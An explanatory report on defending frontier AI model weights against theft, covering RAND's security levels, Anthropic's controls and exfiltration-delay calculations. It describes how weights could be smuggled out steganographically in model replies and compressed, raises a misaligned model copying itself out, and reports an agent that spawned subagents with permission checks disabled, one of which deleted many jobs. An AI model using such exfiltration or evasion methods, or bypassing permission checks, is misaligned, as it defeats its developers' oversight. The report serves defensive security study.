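# Defence in depth for AI model weights: bandwidth limits, transfer rules, traffic classification and key revocation

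## Model weights, the four layers and what counts as a failure

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model turns an input into a reply. In a frontier model, one of the most capable that exist, they fill a file of roughly a terabyte. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable hardware can run the model, so developers try to keep the file inside their data centres. Four kinds of control help them do this: a cap on how much data may leave, rules on who may move what, inspection of outgoing traffic, and encryption with keys that the developer can revoke. Each has gaps that a competent thief can find. Defence in depth means using several together, so that when one fails the others still protect the file.

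Much of the public discussion starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. RAND's researchers interviewed more than thirty people from AI companies, the security industry and government about how someone might steal weights and what it would take to stop them.

### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training, which is the expensive part. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The thief still needs the model's architecture (the layout of the network that the weights fit into) and the computing power to run it. RAND thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

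The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains. Filters and usage monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they do not apply to a stolen copy. The copy still has the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but whoever holds the weights can remove that training too, as Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres.

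The theft of model weights cannot be undone. A company can change a leaked password because it still runs the system that accepts it, but stolen weights work offline, without any system the developer controls, and the thief can copy them again. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and it cites press reports on a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

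The defender's main advantage is the size of the weights. A password is only a dozen characters, and the ideas behind a model are often small too. Some can leak through a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes. But nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights or read it out over the telephone, which is why the think tank IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. Weights have to leave over a network, on a device or through some improvised channel.

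That advantage is smaller than it looks, even for a terabyte file. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight is reduced to 4 bits, and that a quarter of some models' weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. It advises defenders to assume an effective size of at most a tenth of the file's. Size also offers no protection unless someone restricts outbound transfers. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data to the public, including passwords and keys, because an access token granted more access than intended.

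### One theft, from entry to use

Suppose a criminal group wants the weights of a company's newest model. It first exploits a known flaw in an outdated media program on an employee's home computer to install software that records keystrokes. The breach of LastPass, a password-manager company, began this way, through a flaw that the program's maker had fixed more than two years earlier.

The group uses the employee's password to enter the company's network, then looks for wider access. In the attack on the Sands casino company, for example, intruders broke into a poorly protected test server, found a senior systems engineer's credentials on it and used them to compromise the rest of the network.

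Next the group has to reach the weights. It could target the central store or an inference server, which holds the weights and uses them to answer users' requests. Often the easier target is an unguarded copy, such as a backup, a checkpoint left over from training, or a temporary duplicate that a researcher forgot to delete. Attackers reached Uber's user data through database backups of this kind.

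The next step is exfiltration, which means moving the file out of its protected environment without authorisation. The routes IAPS lists are the main network, the separate management network that technicians use to administer the machines, and covert channels. Once the file is out, the group loads it onto its own hardware and removes the model's safeguards.

An insider can skip the first two stages, and the model itself could too. Thiergart argues that developers should treat advanced AI systems as a new type of insider threat, because a misaligned one might try to copy itself out.

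Ordinary computer security (prompt software updates, strong logins, staff who recognise fraudulent emails) is meant to stop intruders from getting in and widening their access. The four layers matter mainly once someone tries to get at the weights. Their designers should therefore assume that an intruder is already inside, as RAND tells companies facing serious criminals or insiders to do.

### The four layers

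A bandwidth limit caps the volume of egress, the data leaving a protected network or building, whatever that data is. For its second-highest security level, RAND wants the cap in hardware, for instance cables that cannot carry more, and suggests a yearly total across all connections of perhaps 5 percent of the size of the weights. At that rate, the whole file would take twenty years to leave, and a tenth of it two years. An intruder who starts a plain bulk copy with an administrator's stolen password gets very little, even if no one recognises the file. But the key that decrypts the weights fits into a single message, so no practical cap would stop it from leaving. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this layer. Some considered it incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use.

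A transfer policy controls who can authorise a transfer of the weights and what route it may take. Under RAND's proposals, setting up a full copy of the weights, for example in a new data centre, requires approval each time from several people, including a senior executive, and the approval covers a fixed number of copies. A lone employee, or an outsider who has taken over that employee's account, cannot then send the file to a server of their own choosing. RAND also wants software to enforce such rules wherever possible, because people make mistakes. For example, senders have misdirected millions of emails meant for the American military (.mil) to addresses in Mali (.ml). A transfer policy does not stop transfers that bypass the approval system, such as a download of the forgotten checkpoint.

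Traffic classification software inspects the content of outgoing data to judge whether it is what it is supposed to be. RAND's list of warning signs includes jumps in throughput, unusually long connections and large amounts of model output that no human could read. A stricter version requires the system to match every communication to a small set of well-understood behaviours and raise an alert at anything else. A classifier can catch an inference server that starts sending out blocks of raw numbers where customers should be getting prose. Steganography, the hiding of data inside ordinary-looking data, is much harder to detect. A reply can read normally while its choice of words encodes a few bits of the weights, and a classifier cannot detect this if the disguise is good enough.

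Encryption restricts who can read the weights. A stolen backup disk of encrypted weights is unreadable without the key, which is kept in a separate system. Before releasing the key, that system can require remote attestation, which is a signed proof from the hardware of what software it is running. Key revocation means that the system rejects all further requests for the key. However, unless special hardware shields them, the weights are in readable form while the inference server computes a reply, and an intruder who controls the machine can copy them from memory without requesting the key. Revoking the key later does not make that copy unreadable.

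RAND proposes confidential computing, in which a sealed-off part of the processor holds the key and runs only audited code that can output nothing except the model's reply. Its experts overwhelmingly favoured this, but in 2024 RAND judged the technology not yet ready for production and noted that the versions for AI chips lacked protection against physical attack. Keys can also leak through side channels, such as the electrical emissions of a working machine. RAND cites researchers who recovered decryption keys from outside the room with $3,000 of equipment.

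A longer-term concern is that the encryption itself could be broken. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called unspecified discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, while a joint statement with other officials described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. ProtoThema mentions the fear that intelligence services already collect encrypted data, hoping to read it later. Someone could do the same with encrypted weights, though the model might well be obsolete by the time the encryption was broken.

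All four layers guard the file, and they do little about a customer who copies the model's behaviour. In distillation, someone sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers, which produces an imitation rather than the model itself. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accuse six China-based AI firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The layers do little here because the answers are small, they leave by a permitted route, they are ordinary text, and the customer never needs a key. Companies can look for suspicious patterns of questions and block the accounts behind them, but that means watching customers.

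In a related technique, model extraction, an attacker tries to calculate the actual weights from the model's replies. Researchers have recovered one component of several OpenAI models through normal customer access. It is unclear whether anyone could get a whole model this way. The experts RAND asked gave answers ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

### When layers fail together

A shop might have a steel shutter, a burglar alarm and a camera. A burglar could cut through the shutter, switch off the alarm, or come in through the roof, where even a working shutter gives no protection. Each of these is a bypass, meaning an attack that succeeds without triggering a layer, whether by defeating it, disabling it or taking a route it does not cover.

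Suppose the alarm and the camera run off the same fuse. Although one detects movement and the other records pictures, a burglar who cuts the power disables both. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single event or weakness makes several layers fail together. Failures are independent when knowing that one layer has failed does not make the failure of another more likely. If cutting the power does not weaken the shutter, and nothing else links the shutter to the alarm, their failures are independent.

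The four layers use different mechanisms, but their failures are not necessarily independent. One administrator may be able to raise the bandwidth cap, edit the list of approvals, retune the classifier and fetch the key. Experts told RAND that even well-defended systems often give a few people "break glass" access, meaning emergency or legal access to sensitive material that can include every relevant encryption key, and that some of the departments concerned are not technically adept. A forgotten, unencrypted copy on an ordinary server is outside all four layers.

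The attacker's skill also links the layers' failures, and engineers cannot design this link away. Most people who try to steal weights will fail at the first layer. Those who get past it tend to be more capable, so one layer's failure is evidence that the next faces a dangerous attacker. Layers that share no components can therefore still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, and multiplying their separate failure rates would then make the defence look better than it is.

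RAND uses "independent" in yet another sense. It calls security layers independent if the security team believes each would hold even if attackers had completely undermined all the others. This demanding test rules out a classifier that works only while the bandwidth cap holds. But the test covers only whether one layer relies on another, so two layers could pass it and still be defeated by the same bribed administrator or by a similar flaw in each.

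A theft succeeds only if usable weights get out, but RAND recommends a stricter standard for defenders. Testers attack each layer separately, and the loss of any one counts as a failure of the system's security, even if the weights never move. That seems right for a defence built on redundancy, because a company that ignores the loss of one layer may not learn that the others are weak until a real thief discovers it. A bandwidth limit is hard to judge by either standard. It slows a theft without blocking it, so whether it has failed depends on whether someone notices and acts before the theft is complete.

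### RAND's five security levels

The number of layers a company needs depends on which attackers it wants to stop. RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and found real-world precedents for the vast majority. It judges that eight are likely feasible only for state-level attackers. Since many vectors are separate paths to the same file, RAND warns that extra spending against one category does not make up for a gap in another. It sorts defences into five levels by the attacker they should stop, and from the third level upwards it specifies how many independent layers a company needs.

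| Level | What the system should stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | None specified |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers | None specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

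The doubling comes from expert judgement, not calculation. RAND reasons that states hold many zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about), so defenders should expect to lose several layers without warning. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder the best state operations. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

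The leading companies appear to be some way below that. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. According to ProtoThema, the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. If both accounts are roughly right, these companies made little progress in eighteen months, and the defences around their weights are at best adequate against criminals and insiders, not foreign intelligence services.

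## Anthropic's limit on outbound bandwidth

Since 2025, Anthropic has limited the outbound bandwidth of the systems that hold its model weights. It described the limit as one of more than 100 new security controls when it released its Claude Opus 4 model. The company announced the release's new protections on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The main public account of them is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

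AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's safeguards to the harm it could do. The relevant threshold is whether a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could not rule it out, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution. One part of the standard deals with misuse by customers, and the other requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3, although both focus more on criminals than on foreign intelligence services.

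### What the limit is for

Many of Anthropic's other new measures follow established practice, but it called the bandwidth limit experimental and gave three reasons for having it.

A company can't sensibly cap its outbound traffic without knowing what that traffic is. Someone has to find each service that sends data out, work out how much it needs to send and decide whether it should be sending anything. Anthropic says the limit forced it to understand and control its data flows, which helped it detect and respond to threats. Even a generous cap can bring this benefit, because a strange transfer is easier to spot once the company has a list of the normal ones.

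Because the weights are so large, a limit also forces a thief to either keep the transfer going for a long time (the next section gives the duration) or exceed the normal rate. Both give the security team a chance to notice, and its systems can then block the traffic. Anthropic expects this to work eventually even against an attacker who has otherwise significantly compromised its systems.

The third reason is to prepare for the possibility, which Anthropic takes seriously, that it will eventually have to keep its weights on airgapped networks, which have no connection to the outside world. Lowering a cap in stages lets a company find out which work depends on outside connections while it can still raise the cap, rather than after it has cut every connection at once.

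In May 2025, the only benefit Anthropic claimed to have already gained from its bandwidth controls was a better understanding of its data flows. It called the controls preliminary and said it expected to reach sufficiently low limits "over time", which implies that the limits were not yet low enough to make an undetected theft very difficult. Anthropic did not publish the rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. It mentioned simulated attacks and outside audits of its security, but gave no results for the limit itself.

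Anthropic made a slightly firmer claim in a February 2026 risk report, saying the limits make large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. This is still weaker than the claim it hoped to make eventually.

### The controls around the limit

Allowlisting is meant to stop a theft at its first step by letting Anthropic's devices run only software the company has approved in advance. A program that records keystrokes should not start even if an employee downloads it. Anthropic claims only that allowlisting and its monitoring software together block less sophisticated malware. Allowlisting on company devices would not have protected the home computer in the LastPass breach. Anthropic has a separate rule for that case, which lets only approved, company-managed devices log in to systems containing weights.

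Intruders can also get in through the software that a company writes or imports. For code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic requires extra review of some changes, a cryptographic signature on each change and a named team responsible for critical parts. These rules also help protect the other layers, since an intruder who could quietly edit the bandwidth limit's settings could switch it off. Claude helps review routine changes, which saves time, but a blind spot in the model could let many bad changes through.

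Allowlisting and code review do not depend on the bandwidth limit. They would stop the same malware and unreviewed code without it.

Under two-party approval, an employee who asks for access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get authorisation from a second person at the time of the request. A thief who has taken over one employee's account therefore still has to deceive or recruit somebody else. The permission expires automatically.

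Two-party approval would also work without the bandwidth limit, but a mistaken approval could do much more damage. Over an uncapped connection of 10 gigabits per second, a terabyte takes about thirteen minutes, so even a short permission could be enough to take everything. Under a tight cap, the permission would expire after only a small part of the file had left. Like other transfer rules, two-party approval doesn't stop an intruder who never requests permission.

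Decoys, or honeypots, are fake systems or files that no employee has a reason to touch. Any contact with one raises an alert, so they help detect an intruder who is inside the network and searching for the weights. Monitoring covers every stage of an attack through central logs, automated alerts about suspicious activity and network intrusion detection. It depends on the bandwidth limit more than the other controls do. Anthropic says that the limit and two-party approval make it easier to monitor who accesses the weights. Without the limit, monitoring and decoys would still raise alerts, but perhaps after the weights had left the network.

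The February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls, some of which cover routes that a bandwidth limit might miss. For example, a thief could try to copy the weights from Anthropic's cloud storage to another account with the same cloud company, and that copy might never cross the connection that Anthropic caps. Two of Anthropic's measures would work even without a bandwidth limit. Anthropic says technical controls prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. It also rejects operations on sensitive resources when the request comes from an unapproved network location, so stolen credentials do not work from the thief's own machines.

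### Who is covered, and the exceptions

The ASL-3 security standard covers politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and roughly ten other groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-days. Anthropic says further testing should confirm that the model would not make the excluded groups meaningfully more dangerous.

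Anthropic also excludes "sophisticated insiders", an exception it added on 14 May 2025, eight days before the announcement. It defines them by access rather than skill, as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. This makes the standard narrower than RAND's SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders. Two-party approval restricts these people, but Anthropic does not promise that it would stop them.

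The exclusion is hard to apply in practice. Anthropic promises protection against criminal groups, which often take over employees' accounts. It therefore has to stop a thief who is using a sophisticated insider's login, even though it doesn't promise to stop the insider. Most of its controls would register the same activity from the same account in both cases.

Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its controls had exceptions and bypasses, which it planned to resolve and reduce. It did not say how many there were or which controls they affected. Two incidents involving other safeguards, both from a risk report published on 14 August 2026, show why such gaps matter. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises that report.

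From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic ran all traffic from its human feedback contractors without the filters that block help with biological weapons. This involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. It was a common-cause failure, because one setting turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged, which was the means of noticing that the filters were off. As a result, the traffic never reached review. Anthropic later searched the exchanges it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

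In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging the employee's AI use. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered the agents because of the deletion, not through monitoring. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping permission checks, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

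No one stole weights in either incident, but an agent that had copied a file would have been harder to notice than one that deleted other people's work.

### Staff at the cloud providers

Anthropic does not control all the buildings that hold its weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their own customers, so their data centres hold copies. When Anthropic announced its arrangement with Microsoft later in 2025, a critic argued in an online discussion that hosting the weights this way breached Anthropic's own policy.

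The critic starts from the policy's promise to protect the weights against corporate espionage teams. If a senior executive at a cloud provider ordered such a team to steal Claude, its members would have almost unlimited physical access to servers that hold the weights. They could alter access logs, or redirect the setup of a new server to a machine of their choosing, and then extract the weights. The critic thought a competent team could do this without zero-days, in which case the exclusion for groups with state-level resources would not apply.

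The critic did not expect this to happen soon, and estimated a chance of about 6 percent that within a year any of the three companies would think trying to steal a competitor's weights was worth the risk. The main complaint was that Anthropic had promised something it probably could not deliver.

Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys its models, including the cloud, but would not discuss particular partnerships. A colleague instead said that the scenario was out of scope, because people at a provider with access to the systems also count as insiders. The critic objected that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, and estimated that the wider reading would extend the exclusion from 50 to 100 people to some 2,000 to 3,000.

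The colleague doubted that number and defined sophisticated insiders more narrowly, as people with authorised access to the weights. They did not know why the policy instead referred to access to "systems that process model weights". Under the narrower definition, Anthropic would be promising to stop a technician who can reach a server but is not authorised to access the weights. The colleague believed that the company met this promise, but added that they did not know all the details and that the judgement was for others to make.

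If provider staff count as sophisticated insiders, Anthropic's promise does not cover them. Otherwise, Anthropic has committed to protecting the weights from them, and outsiders have little published evidence to judge whether it does. The critic's reading of the policy is more convincing, because the policy discusses employees and partners' data centres separately and so gives readers little reason to count a partner's staff as insiders, but this does not settle whether those staff could steal the weights.

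Another participant thought they could not, and pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, the technology beneath its cloud servers. Amazon designed it so that even its most privileged staff have no mechanism for reaching customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine the claim. The critic replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it. Both could be right, because a design may stop a lone technician but fail against a team that has time to open and modify the machine while an executive keeps others away.

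A bandwidth limit offers little protection in either case. It restricts data crossing a network boundary, but someone standing at the server can copy the weights to a drive and carry it out. The redirected server is arguably worse, because Anthropic's own deployment process would deliver the weights to the thief. New inference servers need the complete file, so the limit has to allow such deliveries, and this one would look routine. A provider may also operate the network equipment that enforces the limit.

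Controls on deployment and on the server are more useful here. Anthropic requires partners to have security equivalent to its own. Its examples, which it does not present as a complete list, include approval for model deployments, audit logs, integrity checks and protection against insiders, but not a bandwidth limit.

### What Anthropic has said since

Anthropic rewrote its policy soon afterwards, and version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. In that month's risk report, the company said it had found the earlier lists of required controls too rigid, so ASL-3 now mostly describes a goal. This made less difference to the bandwidth limit than it might seem, because the old standard had never required one by name. Anthropic revised the policy again in April, May and July. Its notes on the April and May versions concern external review and the threshold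 for biological and chemical weapons, not weight security.

The February risk report did not resolve the cloud dispute. Anthropic kept corporate espionage within scope and still defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process the weights, but did not say whether a cloud provider's staff count. It claimed that the weights would be difficult to steal for most attackers other than sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers. In the part of its public safety roadmap dated 22 February, Anthropic promised to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they were then, but said it could not guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

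In February 2026 Anthropic also assessed the danger that a model might copy its own weights out. Its separate report of 11 February, on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage, includes a section on weight security.

The August risk report lists the same ten controls as February's, according to ai.rud.is, but Anthropic withheld caveats about six of them and did not say which six. In February it had marked redacted text for only one control, two-party approval. Anthropic may have found more weaknesses, or it may only have become more careful about publishing them. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days.

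Anthropic also expects theft to become harder to prevent. It is adding computing power from several providers, some with less mature security than others, and it thinks AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defenders'. As the company verifies customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, stealing the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison.

Anthropic's plans for isolated networks changed several times during the year. On 19 February, its roadmap proposed a small mock-up of a secure research environment, with isolated networks and a few limited remote connections, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*. Another candidate was a study of whether the company could use confidential computing throughout a model's development, which is more relevant to the cloud dispute. By 2 April, Anthropic had chosen the mock-up and a project to verify which weights produced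 a given output. The verification project would help more against tampering than against theft.

On 5 May Anthropic said that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. It postponed the first phase of the project from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on general security improvements. On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype and planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". An inference system that serves outside customers has to receive questions and return answers, so isolation here presumably means a very narrow connection, not a complete air gap. If so, that connection would still need something like a bandwidth limit.

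Most of the work on the prototype was measuring how much the isolation would slow staff down. Anthropic said it had not focused on the physical security such an environment would need, which is the weakness at issue in the cloud dispute. On the same day, it added data-centre physical security to a set of goals due by 1 July 2027. One reason it gave was the growth of its own data centres, so the new goal may do little to limit who can reach the servers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

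## How long a bandwidth limit delays a theft

Anthropic's bandwidth limit is secret, but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long a limit would delay a theft from a hypothetical developer, using figures that roughly fit GPT-4.

In their scenario, the thief has already taken over an inference server and can read the unencrypted weights on it, but cannot enter the building and copy them to a USB drive. The server has only as much bandwidth as customer traffic requires, and the developer checks that everything leaving it looks like ordinary model output. So the thief opens many fake accounts, asks the model questions, and makes the server hide pieces of the weights in its replies.

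The delay therefore comes from both the bandwidth limit, which caps how fast data can leave, and traffic classification, which stops the thief from using all of that capacity to send raw weights.

### The formula

The number of days the theft takes is

T = M × c / (E × N × s)

- M is the size of the weights in bits. Brown and colleagues use 2.88 × 10^13 bits, or 3.6 terabytes, for a model with 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each.
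- c is the fraction of that size left after the thief compresses the weights. Without compression, c is 1. They use 1/32, which leaves half a bit per weight.
- E is the number of bits an average user receives each day. For a text-only service they assume ten pages, or 240,000 bits.
- N is the number of accounts the thief uses each day. They use 200,000, which is 0.2 percent of an assumed 100 million daily users, on the view that a larger share would look suspicious.
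- s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. They use 0.1, because other researchers have managed to hide up to 5 bits in a word, and a word takes about 40 bits to send.

The delay in days is the amount the thief has to send divided by the amount that can leave in a day. With text only, the daily amount is 4.8 × 10^9 bits, or 0.6 gigabytes. The full-size weights would take 6,000 days to send, more than sixteen years. At 1/32 of their size, they would take about 188 days.

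The thief must also go undetected that whole time. If p is the probability that the defender detects the theft on any given day, a theft that takes T days has a (1 − p)^T chance of finishing undetected. Brown and colleagues set p at 0.001. A theft lasting 6,000 days then has about a 0.2 percent chance of success, and one lasting 188 days has an 83 percent chance.

They repeat the estimate for services that also send images, voice and video. The table gives the time each theft would take, with the chance of finishing undetected in brackets.

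| What an average user receives each day | Full-size weights | Weights at 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days (0.2%) | 188 days (83%) |
| Text and one image | 118 days (89%) | 3.7 days (99.6%) |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days (99.4%) | 4.5 hours (over 99.9%) |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours (over 99.9%) | 7 minutes (over 99.9%) |

The video service is hypothetical, but many services already produce images. One image a day per user helps the thief more than the compression does, because it multiplies the average user's traffic by 51, while the compression shrinks the file by a factor of 32.

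Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model separate from the machines that make images, voice and video, and allowing the server that holds its weights to send out only text. The theft would then take as long as the first row of the table shows. This would not help with a model that generates images itself.

### How quickly the defender has to notice

Solving the second formula for p gives the daily detection probability a defender needs. To catch 99 percent of thieves, p must be 1 − 0.01^(1/T), which is about 2.4 percent for the 188-day theft and about 71 percent for the 3.7-day theft.

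Real intrusions give some idea of how long a thief could go unnoticed. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out in 2025. Half of all intruders went unnoticed for more than 14 days. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities. Some intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor for network equipment, went unnoticed for nearly 400 days.

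If the chance of detection, p, is the same every day, a median of 122 days until detection means p is about 0.6 percent. The 188-day theft would then succeed about a third of the time, and the 3.7-day theft 98 percent of the time. At the overall median of 14 days, p is nearly 5 percent and the 188-day theft almost never succeeds, but the 3.7-day theft would still succeed about 83 percent of the time. A delay of a few days is therefore not much use against a quiet intruder unless the developer detects intrusions far faster than most organisations do.

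Brown and colleagues' own p of 0.1 percent implies a median of almost two years, which looks too pessimistic next to these figures. However, Mandiant can count only intrusions that are eventually discovered, so the true medians are probably longer. An inference server also differs from an office network. It does one repetitive job, which should make odd behaviour easier to spot, but its workload varies a lot between requests, which could help a thief hide.

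A long theft can also be harder to investigate. Kutscher warns that many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. If one of them discovered a 188-day theft near its end, it would have logs for less than half of that period and might not be able to tell how much of the file had been stolen.

### What the formula leaves out

The calculation's main weakness, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge, is that p, the daily risk, stays the same whatever the thief does. Doubling the number of fake accounts would halve the time needed without raising p, so the thief should always use more. The only limit on the number is the ceiling of 200,000 accounts, which is a guess.

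Suppose instead that the daily risk of being caught rises in proportion to the amount the thief sends. Sending twice as much each day would then mean twice the risk for half as long, and the overall chance of success would barely change. A tighter bandwidth limit would slow the theft without making the thief more likely to be caught. Compression would still help the thief, because it reduces the total amount to send.

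Or the risk might jump once traffic passes some threshold, because an alarm goes off. A careful thief would then stay below the threshold, even if the connection could carry more. So assuming a fixed p makes delay look most useful. That assumption fits a defender who finds intruders through routine maintenance or an outside tip better than one who finds them by watching the traffic.

The inputs are also getting old. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (Brown and Mazeika, 2024) presented an earlier version of the calculation, and the later study kept its assumptions about a model like GPT-4. Ten pages a day is probably too low for customers who now use AI agents to write software, and a higher figure would shorten every time in the table. Brown and colleagues also leave out a factor that helps the defender. The thief would have to use computing power on the hijacked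 server to compress the weights, and somebody might notice, although the thief could limit this by working on a small piece at a time.

### How much smaller a thief can make the weights

Most of their experiments were about c. They compressed two small, openly available models, then trained them a little further to recover the lost performance, as a thief would have time to do after the theft. They tested the resulting models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

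| Model | Bits per weight | Fraction of 16-bit size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion weights) | 16 | 1 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | about 1/8 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | about 1/14 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | about 1/28 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B (7 billion weights) | 16 | 1 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | about 1/5 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | about 1/7 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | about 1/11 | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost less than two points when compressed to about a fourteenth of its size. Repairing it took extra training on a billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), roughly 0.01 percent of what the original training used. When Brown and colleagues gave the same extra training to a network with random weights, it scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed weights.

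The 7-billion-weight model did much worse, losing 22 points when compressed to about an eleventh of its size. Brown and colleagues repaired it with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as they used for the smaller model, so it's unclear whether the larger model was harder to compress or just needed more repair.

Neither test reached 1/32, the value in the researchers' calculation. They also claim that thieves could compress a model 100-fold with little loss. The evidence for this is much weaker and comes mainly from Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights. They compressed it to 0.1 bits per weight, or 1/160 of its size, and found that the resulting numbers were still close to the originals. But they lacked the resources to run full evaluations, so they did not establish that the compressed model could still answer questions well. The hypothetical target, with 1.8 trillion weights,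 is about 26 times larger than Llama-3-70B.

They think compression could help a thief because larger models seem to compress more easily. *All for 1-Bit* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check. It reduced the main weights of several models to one bit each, without retraining those weights, and compared average accuracy across seven tests. Within each model family, larger models lost less accuracy. Qwen3 lost 14 points at 8 billion weights, 13 at 14 billion and 8 at 32 billion.

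Even so, Llama-3-70B fell from 79 to 62, with ten times as many bits as in Brown and colleagues' most extreme case. Scores fell further on harder tasks. An instruction-trained version of the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 dropped from 90 to 50 on a programming test and from 95 to 65 on school mathematics. A thief could reduce these losses by retraining the model, which Zhao and colleagues deliberately avoided. Still, people steal a frontier model for its performance on hard tasks, and a model that loses little on a multiple-choice exam may lose more on those tasks.

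The completed tests support a c of roughly 1/10 for a thief who wants most of the model's ability, in line with RAND's advice to assume an effective size of at most a tenth. With this value, the formula gives a delay of 600 days for a text-only service and 12 days for one with images. A developer that already stores its weights at 8 bits should start from that smaller file and expect compression to shrink it less.

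### Changing the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues also tried three ways of making the weights less attractive to steal. The first was extra training that made the weights harder to compress. The gain was only 3 to 10 percent, which would add 6 to 19 days to the 188-day theft if it carried over to a large model.

The second, which the researcher Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023, was to keep rearranging the weights so that the model gives the same answers but pieces stolen on different days no longer fit together. Shlegeris also noted that a thief could get around this by converting every piece to a standard arrangement before sending it. Brown and colleagues tried this attack and found that it took little compute for a single layer of a model, but that recovering all the layers at once was much harder.

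Brown and colleagues preferred the third, a watermark that records where and when the developer made a particular copy. Adding it to a layer takes a tenth of a second. The watermark does not slow a theft, but if a stolen model turns up later, the developer can read it to find out which copy leaked. It survived further training on 1.2 million tokens without errors, but repairing the compressed Qwen2-1.5B took about 800 times as many tokens. They also did not test the watermark against a thief who was trying to remove it.

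### Shrinking the customers' traffic

Defenders can use compression as well. Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024) proposed compressing a model's replies so that developers could set tighter upload limits. He gave this about a 60 percent chance of being a useful line of defence.

A developer cannot set its bandwidth limit below what its customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026) estimates that OpenAI sends out roughly a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is also roughly a terabyte. A thief who used all of that bandwidth could therefore take the model in about a day.

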